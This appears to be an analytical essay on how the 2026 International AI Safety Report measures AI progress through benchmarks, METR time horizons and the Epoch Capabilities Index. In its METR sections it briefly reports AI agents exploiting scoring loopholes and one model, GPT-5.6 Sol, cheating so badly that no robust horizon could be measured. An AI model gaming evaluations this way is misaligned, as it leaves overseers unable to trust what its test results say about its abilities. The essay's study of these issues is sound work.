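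### The charted tests in late 2026

The 2026 chart ends in November 2025. The table compares each test's score from around that time, or the nearest earlier score, with what had happened to the test a year later. GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath have recent scores to compare. For several others, the main change in 2026 was that prominent testers stopped relying on them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and versions of MATH, AIME and MMLU as "legacy evaluations".

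| Test | Score near the chart's end, or earlier | Best documented score or status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.9%, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | At least 94.8%, August 2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 25%, October 2025, or about 44% of the valid problems | 87% on the corrected version, June 2026 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Not identified on the chart | 98% on the corrected version, September 2026 |
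| SWE-bench Verified | Over 60% in the First Key Update, over 70% in its press release, October 2025 | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026; Epoch AI labels it flawed |
| MATH | 94.8%, o1, 2024 | Artificial Analysis lists its 500-problem version as legacy |
| AIME | 57%, s1 on the 2024 papers | Artificial Analysis lists the 2025 papers as legacy |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 26%, August 2025 | Artificial Analysis replaced it with HLE-Diamond in October 2026 |
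| ARC-AGI | o3's result, December 2024 | 99.9% on a later version, ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 |
| MMLU | Over 90% | Artificial Analysis lists a harder version, MMLU-Pro, as legacy |

The November 2025 figure for GPQA Diamond comes from CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results. The August 2026 figure comes from a similar site, LLM Reference, which took it from Epoch AI's data on Gemini 3.7 Flash. That result ranks sixth on the site's list, so the top score was probably slightly higher.

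Scores on the two tests rose at very different rates over almost the same months. On GPQA Diamond, the best documented score rose by about three points in nine months, little more than the standard error of the difference. On FrontierMath's first three tiers, the share of valid problems that the best model solved roughly doubled in eight months, from about 44% to 87%. A comparable jump was impossible on GPQA Diamond, because the best model had only eight points left to gain, though models may also have improved faster at mathematics than at science.

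The chart's FrontierMath line quickly became far too low, and its GPQA Diamond line, though still nearly correct, is little help in judging what newer models can do.

Some of the text is older than the chart beside it. The GPQA score of over 80% in §1.2 dates from Gemini 2.5, but Gemini 3 Pro was scoring above 90% by the chart's last month.

Most of the delay comes from the annual schedule. The 2026 Report came out between two and three months after its data ended. The First Key Update had a similar lag, publishing an August score for Humanity's Last Exam in October. The 2025 Report took less than two months, although o3 still arrived during that time. If the next edition appears in February 2027 with data up to the previous November, the newest data in the current chart will be 15 months old by then. Drafting and review will account for only about three of those months, so faster drafting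 would help much less than updating the chart between editions. Epoch AI already updates its data as new models come out. A linked live chart would be more current, but the advisory panel and other reviewers would not have checked the new points.

### The entry on novel insight

The summary table in §1.2 of the Report lists mathematics and science problems that "require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" among the tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do. That statement became outdated faster than any of the Report's scores.

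The entry was already hard to reconcile with the rest of the section, where Bengio and colleagues also report that AI systems had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. They add that such advances often depended less on the latest models than on how researchers built models into larger systems, which may be why the entry was still "no".

Several results in 2026 contradicted it. Adamczewski and Bloom list three in *FrontierMath Erdős*. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In August, OpenAI published new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

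Then, on 20 November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for more than 150 years, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove it without novel insight.

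Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. Someone could therefore defend the table by saying that the insight was partly human. The results on FrontierMath Erdős answer this objection better, because GPT-6 Astra solved its two problems without human guidance. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, also allowed no human input in its October round. Thirty experts graded the answers to ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system that coordinated the model's work solved nine. These problems were easier than the open ones because mathematicians already had solutions of at most 12 pages.

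The evidence outside mathematics is more limited. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

These successes don't mean that AI can usually solve an open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that companies announce successes and rarely disclose failures, so the success rate is unknown. In their own test, AI solved two of 68 problems under a fixed budget. An accurate entry for late 2026 would be that AI can solve some problems requiring novel insight, including a few of the most famous, but still fails at most of the hard open problems it attempts.

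## How does the report measure progress by the length of tasks?

The 2026 Report's chart of agent performance, in §1.3, uses human working time as its scale, which avoids the ceiling of a percentage score. It shows the *time horizon* of AI agents, which is the length of task at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long people need, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the organisation's latest measurements.

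### From 170 tasks to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They combined three collections into a set of 170 tasks.

| Collection | Tasks | Time people need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data between formats by inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
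| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a program that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing what it does |

The very short tasks are there for early models such as GPT-2, which could do almost nothing longer. A program scores every task automatically.

Kwa and colleagues first timed people on the tasks, gathering more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. METR staff timed the shortest tasks, and contractors attempted the rest. Most contractors had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR paid HCAST contractors bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times.

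A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean because it predicted AI performance better. They estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks for which they had no usable human time. They counted each RE-Bench task as eight hours because that was the time limit they gave people.

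Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times, using a scaffold that let it run commands and edit files. The researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. RE-Bench tasks are scored on a continuous scale, so an attempt at one counted as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

They then fitted a curve for each agent:

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

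Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), turns any number into a probability. When a task's length equals the horizon, the part in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%. The other fitted number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, so the two horizons are far apart when the slope is gentle.

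Finally, the researchers plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. On this line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. At 80% success, the horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days.

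Kwa and colleagues measured the uncertainty by resampling their data 10,000 times, randomly picking groups of similar tasks, then tasks within those groups, then individual attempts at those tasks. The resulting 95% interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days.

Each model's horizon is much less certain than the slope of the trend. Using the original tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to 21 hours. Much of this error is common to all the models. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes.

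The interval for the slope assumes a single steady trend, but Kwa and colleagues already had evidence against that assumption. o3 was further above the trend line than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.006), and a trend fitted only to models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days.

### Two hours or half an hour?

Bengio and colleagues don't explain why they moved from the 50% horizon in the First Key Update to the 80% horizon in the 2026 Report, and the two documents' figures suggest different growth rates. At 50% success, growth from 18 minutes to two hours in a year is 2.7 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. At 80%, growth from ten minutes to 30 is 1.6 doublings, or one every 7.6 months. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal rates at the two success levels over six years, so the difference probably comes from rounding and from which models were at each end of the comparison. Still,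 the First Key Update's figures from October 2025 already pointed to much faster growth than the seven-month doubling the Report used four months later.

The 2026 Report also has several versions of the current figure.

| Part of the 2026 Report | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| §1.2 | Just over two hours | 25 minutes |
| §1.3 | None | 30 minutes |
| Technical supplement | 2.5 hours | About 20 to 30 minutes |

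The pair of figures in §1.2 evidently describes GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, gives METR's results for that model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The supplement's 2.5 hours is between METR's figures for GPT-5 (138 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes). METR added the latter to its page on 19 November 2025, shortly before the Report's cut-off. §1.2 and §1.3 also cite different sources alongside Kwa and colleagues, so the writers may have updated some passages and not others. These differences hardly matter, because METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 68 to 281 minutes.

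### The four-hour figure

One claim in the supplement is harder to reconcile with the rest. Bengio and colleagues write that models with 50% success at 2.5 hours fall below 25% at four hours. The formula allows a check. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so a curve with 50% at 150 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes has a slope of

*β* = ln 4 ÷ ln(150 ÷ 25) = 0.77.

For a four-hour (240-minute) task, the odds of success are then (150 ÷ 240)^0.77, or about 0.70 to 1, which is a 41% chance. Using 20 or 30 minutes for the 80% horizon changes this only to 42% or 40%. The chance of success falls to 25% at about ten hours. A 25% chance at four hours would require a slope three times as steep, which would put the 80% horizon at 83 minutes instead of 25.

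The figure may come from raw success rates instead of a fitted curve. METR publishes its raw data. According to its summary of GPT-5's results, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With results this uneven, an average over a few tasks near four hours could easily be below 25% by chance.

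Alternatively, the figure may cover tasks of four hours *or more*. The curve predicts 29% at eight hours and 19% at sixteen, so an average over long tasks could be close to the supplement's number.

The shape of the curve could also be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A single slope therefore understates how quickly success falls on longer tasks. But this can't explain much of the gap. Even if the whole drop from 80% to 50% happened between 30 minutes and 2.5 hours, the same slope would give a 40% success rate on four-hour tasks.

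Of the three explanations, the most likely seems to be that the claim is based on an average over tasks of four hours or more. Its wording makes agents look much less capable on half-day tasks than the Report's other figures imply.

### Extending the line to 2030

In §1.3, Bengio and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, still at 80% success. With a doubling every seven months, task length grows from 30 minutes in November 2025 to two hours in January 2027. It reaches about 70 hours, or nearly nine eight-hour working days, by early 2030, and about 210 hours, more than a working month, by the end of that year. "Several days" is therefore a fair estimate for early 2030 but a cautious one for the end of the year.

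The uncertainty in the doubling time makes a large difference over four years. Kwa and colleagues' interval of 166 to 240 days implies a task length of about 40 to 290 hours in early 2030.

The researchers also estimated when AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees have often learned how an organisation works and started producing value by then. Their central estimate was mid-2029. If progress instead followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, there was about a 50% chance that the date would fall in late 2026 or 2027. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, neither of which is included in their calculated range.

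Bengio and colleagues repeat the second warning and note that success falls as tasks get longer. But they extend the line only at the seven-month rate. A second line at the faster rate would have been more informative, because the paper they cite had already reported that rate.

### METR's measurements in 2026

METR revised its tasks in January 2026, shortly before the Report came out. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228 (METR, 2026). The removed or changed tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let an agent earn credit without doing the work. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software built by the UK AI Security Institute, but the move had little effect on the results.

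With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the recent trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

The table shows how much the doubling time matters. The last two columns start from the Report's figure of 30 minutes for November 2025 and assume that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon.

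| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | January 2027 | Early 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Report, based on 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 2 hours | 70 hours |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 5 hours | 1,600 hours |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 14 hours | 70,000 hours |

The last row corresponds to tasks that would take one person about 35 years, which is not a sensible forecast from two years of data. METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR couldn't retest the oldest models and reused their earlier horizons.

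The Report's figure of 2.5 hours at 50% success was also out of date by the time the Report appeared. METR had published a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, just after the cut-off, and raised it to 5 hours 20 minutes in January. These numbers changed again in March, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves.

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news outlet The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

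If a working week is 40 hours and the result is at 50% success, the 2026 Report's trend of doubling every seven months would have reached that length in about March 2028, a year and a half after September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already available. The 3.6-month doubling time also fits METR's earlier results. GPT-5 had a revised horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, and growing from there to 40 hours in 13 months means doubling about every 3.7 months. The comparison is rough because the newest figure comes from a different set of tasks.

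A 40-hour horizon would correspond to about seven to ten hours at 80% success if the old ratio of four to six still holds. Extending the Report's charted line to September 2026 gives about 80 minutes. The Report's projection of hours-long tasks by 2027 has therefore probably already come true, and its 2030 projection looks much too low unless progress slows sharply.

### Too few long tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but METR has to measure it with a limited set of tasks. It can only do this well if the agents fail a reasonable number of them, and by 2026 the best agents were failing too few, which is a form of saturation.

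The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the January revision raised this to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, with the top of its interval falling from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the larger suite "nearly saturated".

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

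METR has responded to this criticism by building longer tasks, and the November update includes some that would take people far longer than the originals. But longer tasks are harder to time. In the January suite, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people doing them, and METR estimated the other 26. The longest horizons, which matter most for the trend, therefore depend most on these estimates.

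Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR searches automatically and by hand for attempts that exploit the scoring, and several people check the suspicious ones. According to Metavert, METR could not produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated.

### Whose two hours?

About half of the human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and Kwa and colleagues left those out when they calculated task lengths. People who succeed are often the faster ones, so excluding failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and AI time horizons too short. They defend the choice by arguing that many failures had little to do with difficulty. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task.

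Applying the method for AI agents to METR's human contractors gives them a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, below o3's, even though they were paid to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low and don't treat it as comparable to the AI figures.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much the timing matters. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which supports METR's claim that the slope is more reliable than any single horizon. But ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks,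 those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, and the slope would be wrong.

The contractors came to each task with little background knowledge, which also affects how to interpret the hours. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's own software on a handful of real problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. For example, a maintainer took five minutes to fix an error about a missing file, and a contractor took 81. In this small test, the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than they fitted the maintainers' times.

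If those ratios hold more widely, a task that takes a contractor two hours might take someone who knows the software only 7 to 24 minutes. METR accepts this point and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. §1.3 compares AI with "human experts" and leaves out that advice, so an official could easily picture an experienced employee and overestimate what the agent can do.

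### Tidy tasks

Most of METR's tasks are much neater than office work. The instructions are complete, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. Bengio and colleagues warn that these differences may make progress look greater than it is.

Kwa and colleagues tested this by scoring their longer tasks against 16 signs of "messiness". Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is good evidence against the claim that progress is confined to the tidiest problems, but a weaker answer to doubts about ordinary jobs, because even the messiest tasks in the comparison were scored automatically. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on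 tasks with automatic scoring.

METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. It has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though the time horizons differ greatly between fields. The First Key Update mentions two such fields, operating a computer by sight and driving a car, where AI was improving at a similar rate from a lower level, but it calls this evidence less robust.

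The November 2026 update included work that depends more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, one of the 2026 Report's writers, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

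Epoch AI reached a similar result when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A horizon of a working week on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week.

### Why 80%?

Critics of the 50% horizon object that few employers would accept work that fails half the time. The 2026 Report uses the 80% horizon, which partly answers this objection and makes sense for readers who want to know what they can delegate. A higher success rate would suit unsupervised work better, but METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar.

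An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. GPT-5 consistently solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently failed another third, so trying again would help only with the rest. If an organisation can learn which tasks an agent handles reliably, an agent with a 50% average may be more useful than that figure suggests.

In 2025, the 50% horizon was probably a better measure than the 80% horizon of how fast the leading models were improving. The Report's 80% figures of under ten minutes and half an hour probably both fall mostly within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. In that range, a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon a lot. They calculate that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold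 increases. The 50% horizon was already past 30 minutes. METR's page shows both horizons, and the Report could do the same.

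## Could one combined index replace the separate charts?

A composite index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for overall capability. In principle, it could replace the four lines on the 2026 Report's main chart with a single line that keeps rising after individual tests are nearly solved. None of the twelve charts in the four documents uses a composite index.

In §1.2 of the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues write that AI performance varies so much between tasks and contexts that a single metric can hardly capture it. They also note that no taxonomy of capabilities is widely accepted. These remarks come closest to explaining why they chart tests separately, but they don't discuss any particular index or say they considered one.

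Any other reason is a guess. Timing may have mattered, because the paper behind Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index is from December 2025, just after the Report's cut-off for evidence. The Report's writers almost certainly knew of the work, though, because its first author, Anson Ho, was in the writing group, and another author, Jean-Stanislas Denain, was an informal reviewer. The lack of an agreed taxonomy of capabilities is also a practical problem, because whoever builds an index has to decide what belongs in it.

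Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which charted the Epoch Capabilities Index five months after the 2026 Report came out, so he probably doesn't firmly object to combined indices.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It predicts the score *P* that an AI model will get on a benchmark:

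*P* = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which METR also uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, *α*, depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty should score 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 2, but only 62% on one with a slope of 0.5.

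Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. A model's capability is then the test's difficulty plus the natural logarithm of the model's odds of success. Model A scores 88% on an easy test with a difficulty of 0, so its capability is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12), or about 2. Model B scores 50% on a hard test with a difficulty of 3. Its odds are even, which adds 0, so its capability is 3. Model B is more capable, even though it scored lower and the two models never took the same test.

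This comparison needs evidence that the hard test is three units harder. Suppose Model L links the two tests because it has taken both, scoring 73% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The 73% puts its capability at 1. A score of 12% means that a model is two units below a test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. In practice, the slopes are also unknown, and the calculation needs many linking models.

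Ho and his co-authors had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models are poorly connected to the rest. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation takes a few seconds. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the formula doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

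The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index.

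Google DeepMind funded the study and employs two of its five authors, so a company whose models the index ranks helped develop the method. Epoch AI owns the index and has published the code.

### Why not just take an average?

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is simpler: a weighted average of scores on a chosen set of tests. The publisher states the weights, so anyone can check the arithmetic. But the average is only fair if every model takes every test, and it levels off as the tests become too easy. The table shows the results of applying the formula above to the same easy and hard tests.

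| Capability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 57% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% | 94% |

Each row adds one unit of capability, but the average rises by 15 points, then 13, then 8. A publisher can fix this by adding harder tests, as Artificial Analysis did in October 2026, but it can't compare the new averages with the old ones unless it also runs the older models on the new tests. A fitted index can add a hard test without retesting every old model, provided enough models link it to the existing tests.

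### What the index shows about the pace of progress

On the paper's scale, the best models improved by an average of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the public scale. The pace changed during that time, and three analyses have estimated the change in slightly different ways.

| Analysis | Earlier pace, per year | Later pace, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
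| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, before and after April 2024 | 0.35 units (about 8 points) | 0.69 units (about 16 points) | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, before and after April 2024, with data from December 2021 | 8.1 points | 15.3 points | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, non-reasoning and reasoning models, with data from 2023 to August 2026 | 6 points | 14 points | 2.3 |

The paper's estimate is weak evidence of an acceleration. When the researchers ran their detection method on artificial data with perfectly steady progress, it found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They had also set the threshold for detecting an acceleration at a doubling of pace, and the real data fell just short.

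Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a more careful test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep. Other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't establish how fast future progress will be.

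WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

The three measures that agree are not independent, because the mathematics index and the general index both include FrontierMath, and all three lean towards mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. The evidence for an acceleration in those two fields is good, but the index can't show that AI progress sped up in every field.

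Reasoning models also brought a one-off jump. In Epoch AI's September data, the two trend lines are nearly five points apart in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of these models. At the earlier pace, a gain of that size would have taken about nine months.

The same data show what an index would have added to the 2026 Report's main chart. When that chart begins, in April 2023, the best model was GPT-4, at 126 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 in June 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 in November 2025. The best score rose by about 4 points in the first 15 months and 23 in the next 17. The 4-point rise is uncertain because GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. Even so, readers would have seen a change of pace that is hard to find in four lines with different starting points and ceilings.

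Ho and his co-authors also used the index to estimate how much progress comes from better methods instead of larger training runs. They compared Meta's Llama models of different sizes, which share a training recipe within each generation, to see how much capability extra computing power adds. Their central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, and that better methods alone would account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units. But estimates of the yearly reduction range from none to fiftyfold, because the results differed widely across the three Llama generations.

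### What a single line adds

The best argument for an index is that it can track progress over a longer period than a single benchmark can. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and a very hard test can't rank weak models. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was clearly better. An index can use easier tests to place such models and harder tests to place today's models on the same scale.

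Scores at the top of the scale are less certain than those in the middle. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the difficulty of those benchmarks is hard to estimate, and the researchers think the method probably overestimates it. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the September data, at 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. No model released between its launch in June and mid-August scored higher. Measurement error could make progress look like a plateau over such a short period, since three points is equivalent to less than three months of progress at the recent pace.

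A faulty grader or a leaked set of answers can badly distort one benchmark's line, but it has less effect on an index that combines dozens of tests. A model's index score also predicts its scores on individual benchmarks fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for 81% of the variation between models on average.

The index also predicts time horizons well. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and tested it on the rest. Index scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores and 62% for the typical benchmark. FrontierMath scores accounted for 97%, but only about ten models could be compared. The index's agreement with time horizons suggests that it measures more than skill at exam questions, though both measures may be biased towards tasks that computers can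 mark.

### What it hides

The most common objection, raised by Bengio and colleagues, is that AI capabilities are too uneven for one number. The data partly support this. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found that two numbers explain most of the differences between models. One is general capability, and the other, which he called "Claudiness", is a profile of strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics.

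For a chart of overall progress, differences between kinds of task matter more than differences between models. If every leading model is good at mathematics but poor at answering questions about Ethiopian culture, an index made mostly of mathematics and reasoning tests will rise steadily without showing the weakness, and the UN panel's reader couldn't tell from it whether the weakness had shrunk.

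Separate indices for different fields are a partial solution. Epoch AI publishes them for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model might have a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160, which would mean that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. But this only works in fields with enough benchmarks, because a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two of a field's benchmarks to get a score for that field.

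A second difficulty is that the index's units are hard to interpret. A score of 150 has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores, whereas readers immediately understand "two-thirds of these bugs" or "a two-hour task". To help, Epoch AI plots the score that a model at each point on the index should get on each benchmark. When it launched the index, it also estimated that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimates.

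The arbitrary scale also affects claims about acceleration. The formula treats a rise from 100 to 110 as equal to a rise from 140 to 150 because it uses a logistic curve, not because ability was measured directly. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another, so progress that appears "twice as fast" on this scale could show a larger or smaller speedup on another. METR's measurements provide some reassurance because they are in hours, although plotting the logarithm of those hours is also a choice.

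Finally, a model's score depends on which benchmarks the index includes. The paper used 38, a later version of the index used 41, and the current one uses 59. Epoch AI added seven in July 2026 alone. Each new result can shift the scores of models that nobody has retested. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier data and 153.1 in September 2026. That 0.9-point drop is small compared with the year's progress, but larger than the 0.8-point gap between the top two models in the September data.

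The index depends on the number of tests in a field as well as their quality. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, the index would in effect count it twice. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code to cover about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores have nearly the same name as the public ones but aren't directly comparable with them.

Companies may also report only the tests on which their models do well. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards. These steps can't remove the advantage developers get from training models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more.

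### What other official reports chose

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has no overall index. It charts the institute's own tests by field, with a line for the best result so far in each. For example, the best models' average success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. An official deciding how to protect a power grid needs that figure more than a general score. The report also describes models that could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design one from start to finish, a difference that an index would hide by averaging the results.

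The Institute does use an outside index for one question, how far open models trail closed ones. It measured the time between the release of a leading closed model and the first open model to match it. The gap was four months on eight tests from Artificial Analysis's index, but up to eight months on METR's time horizons. The Institute suggests that trailing developers may focus more on popular benchmarks, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. Either way, a government that relied only on the index could believe it had four months, rather than up to eight, to prepare before dangerous capabilities became freely available.

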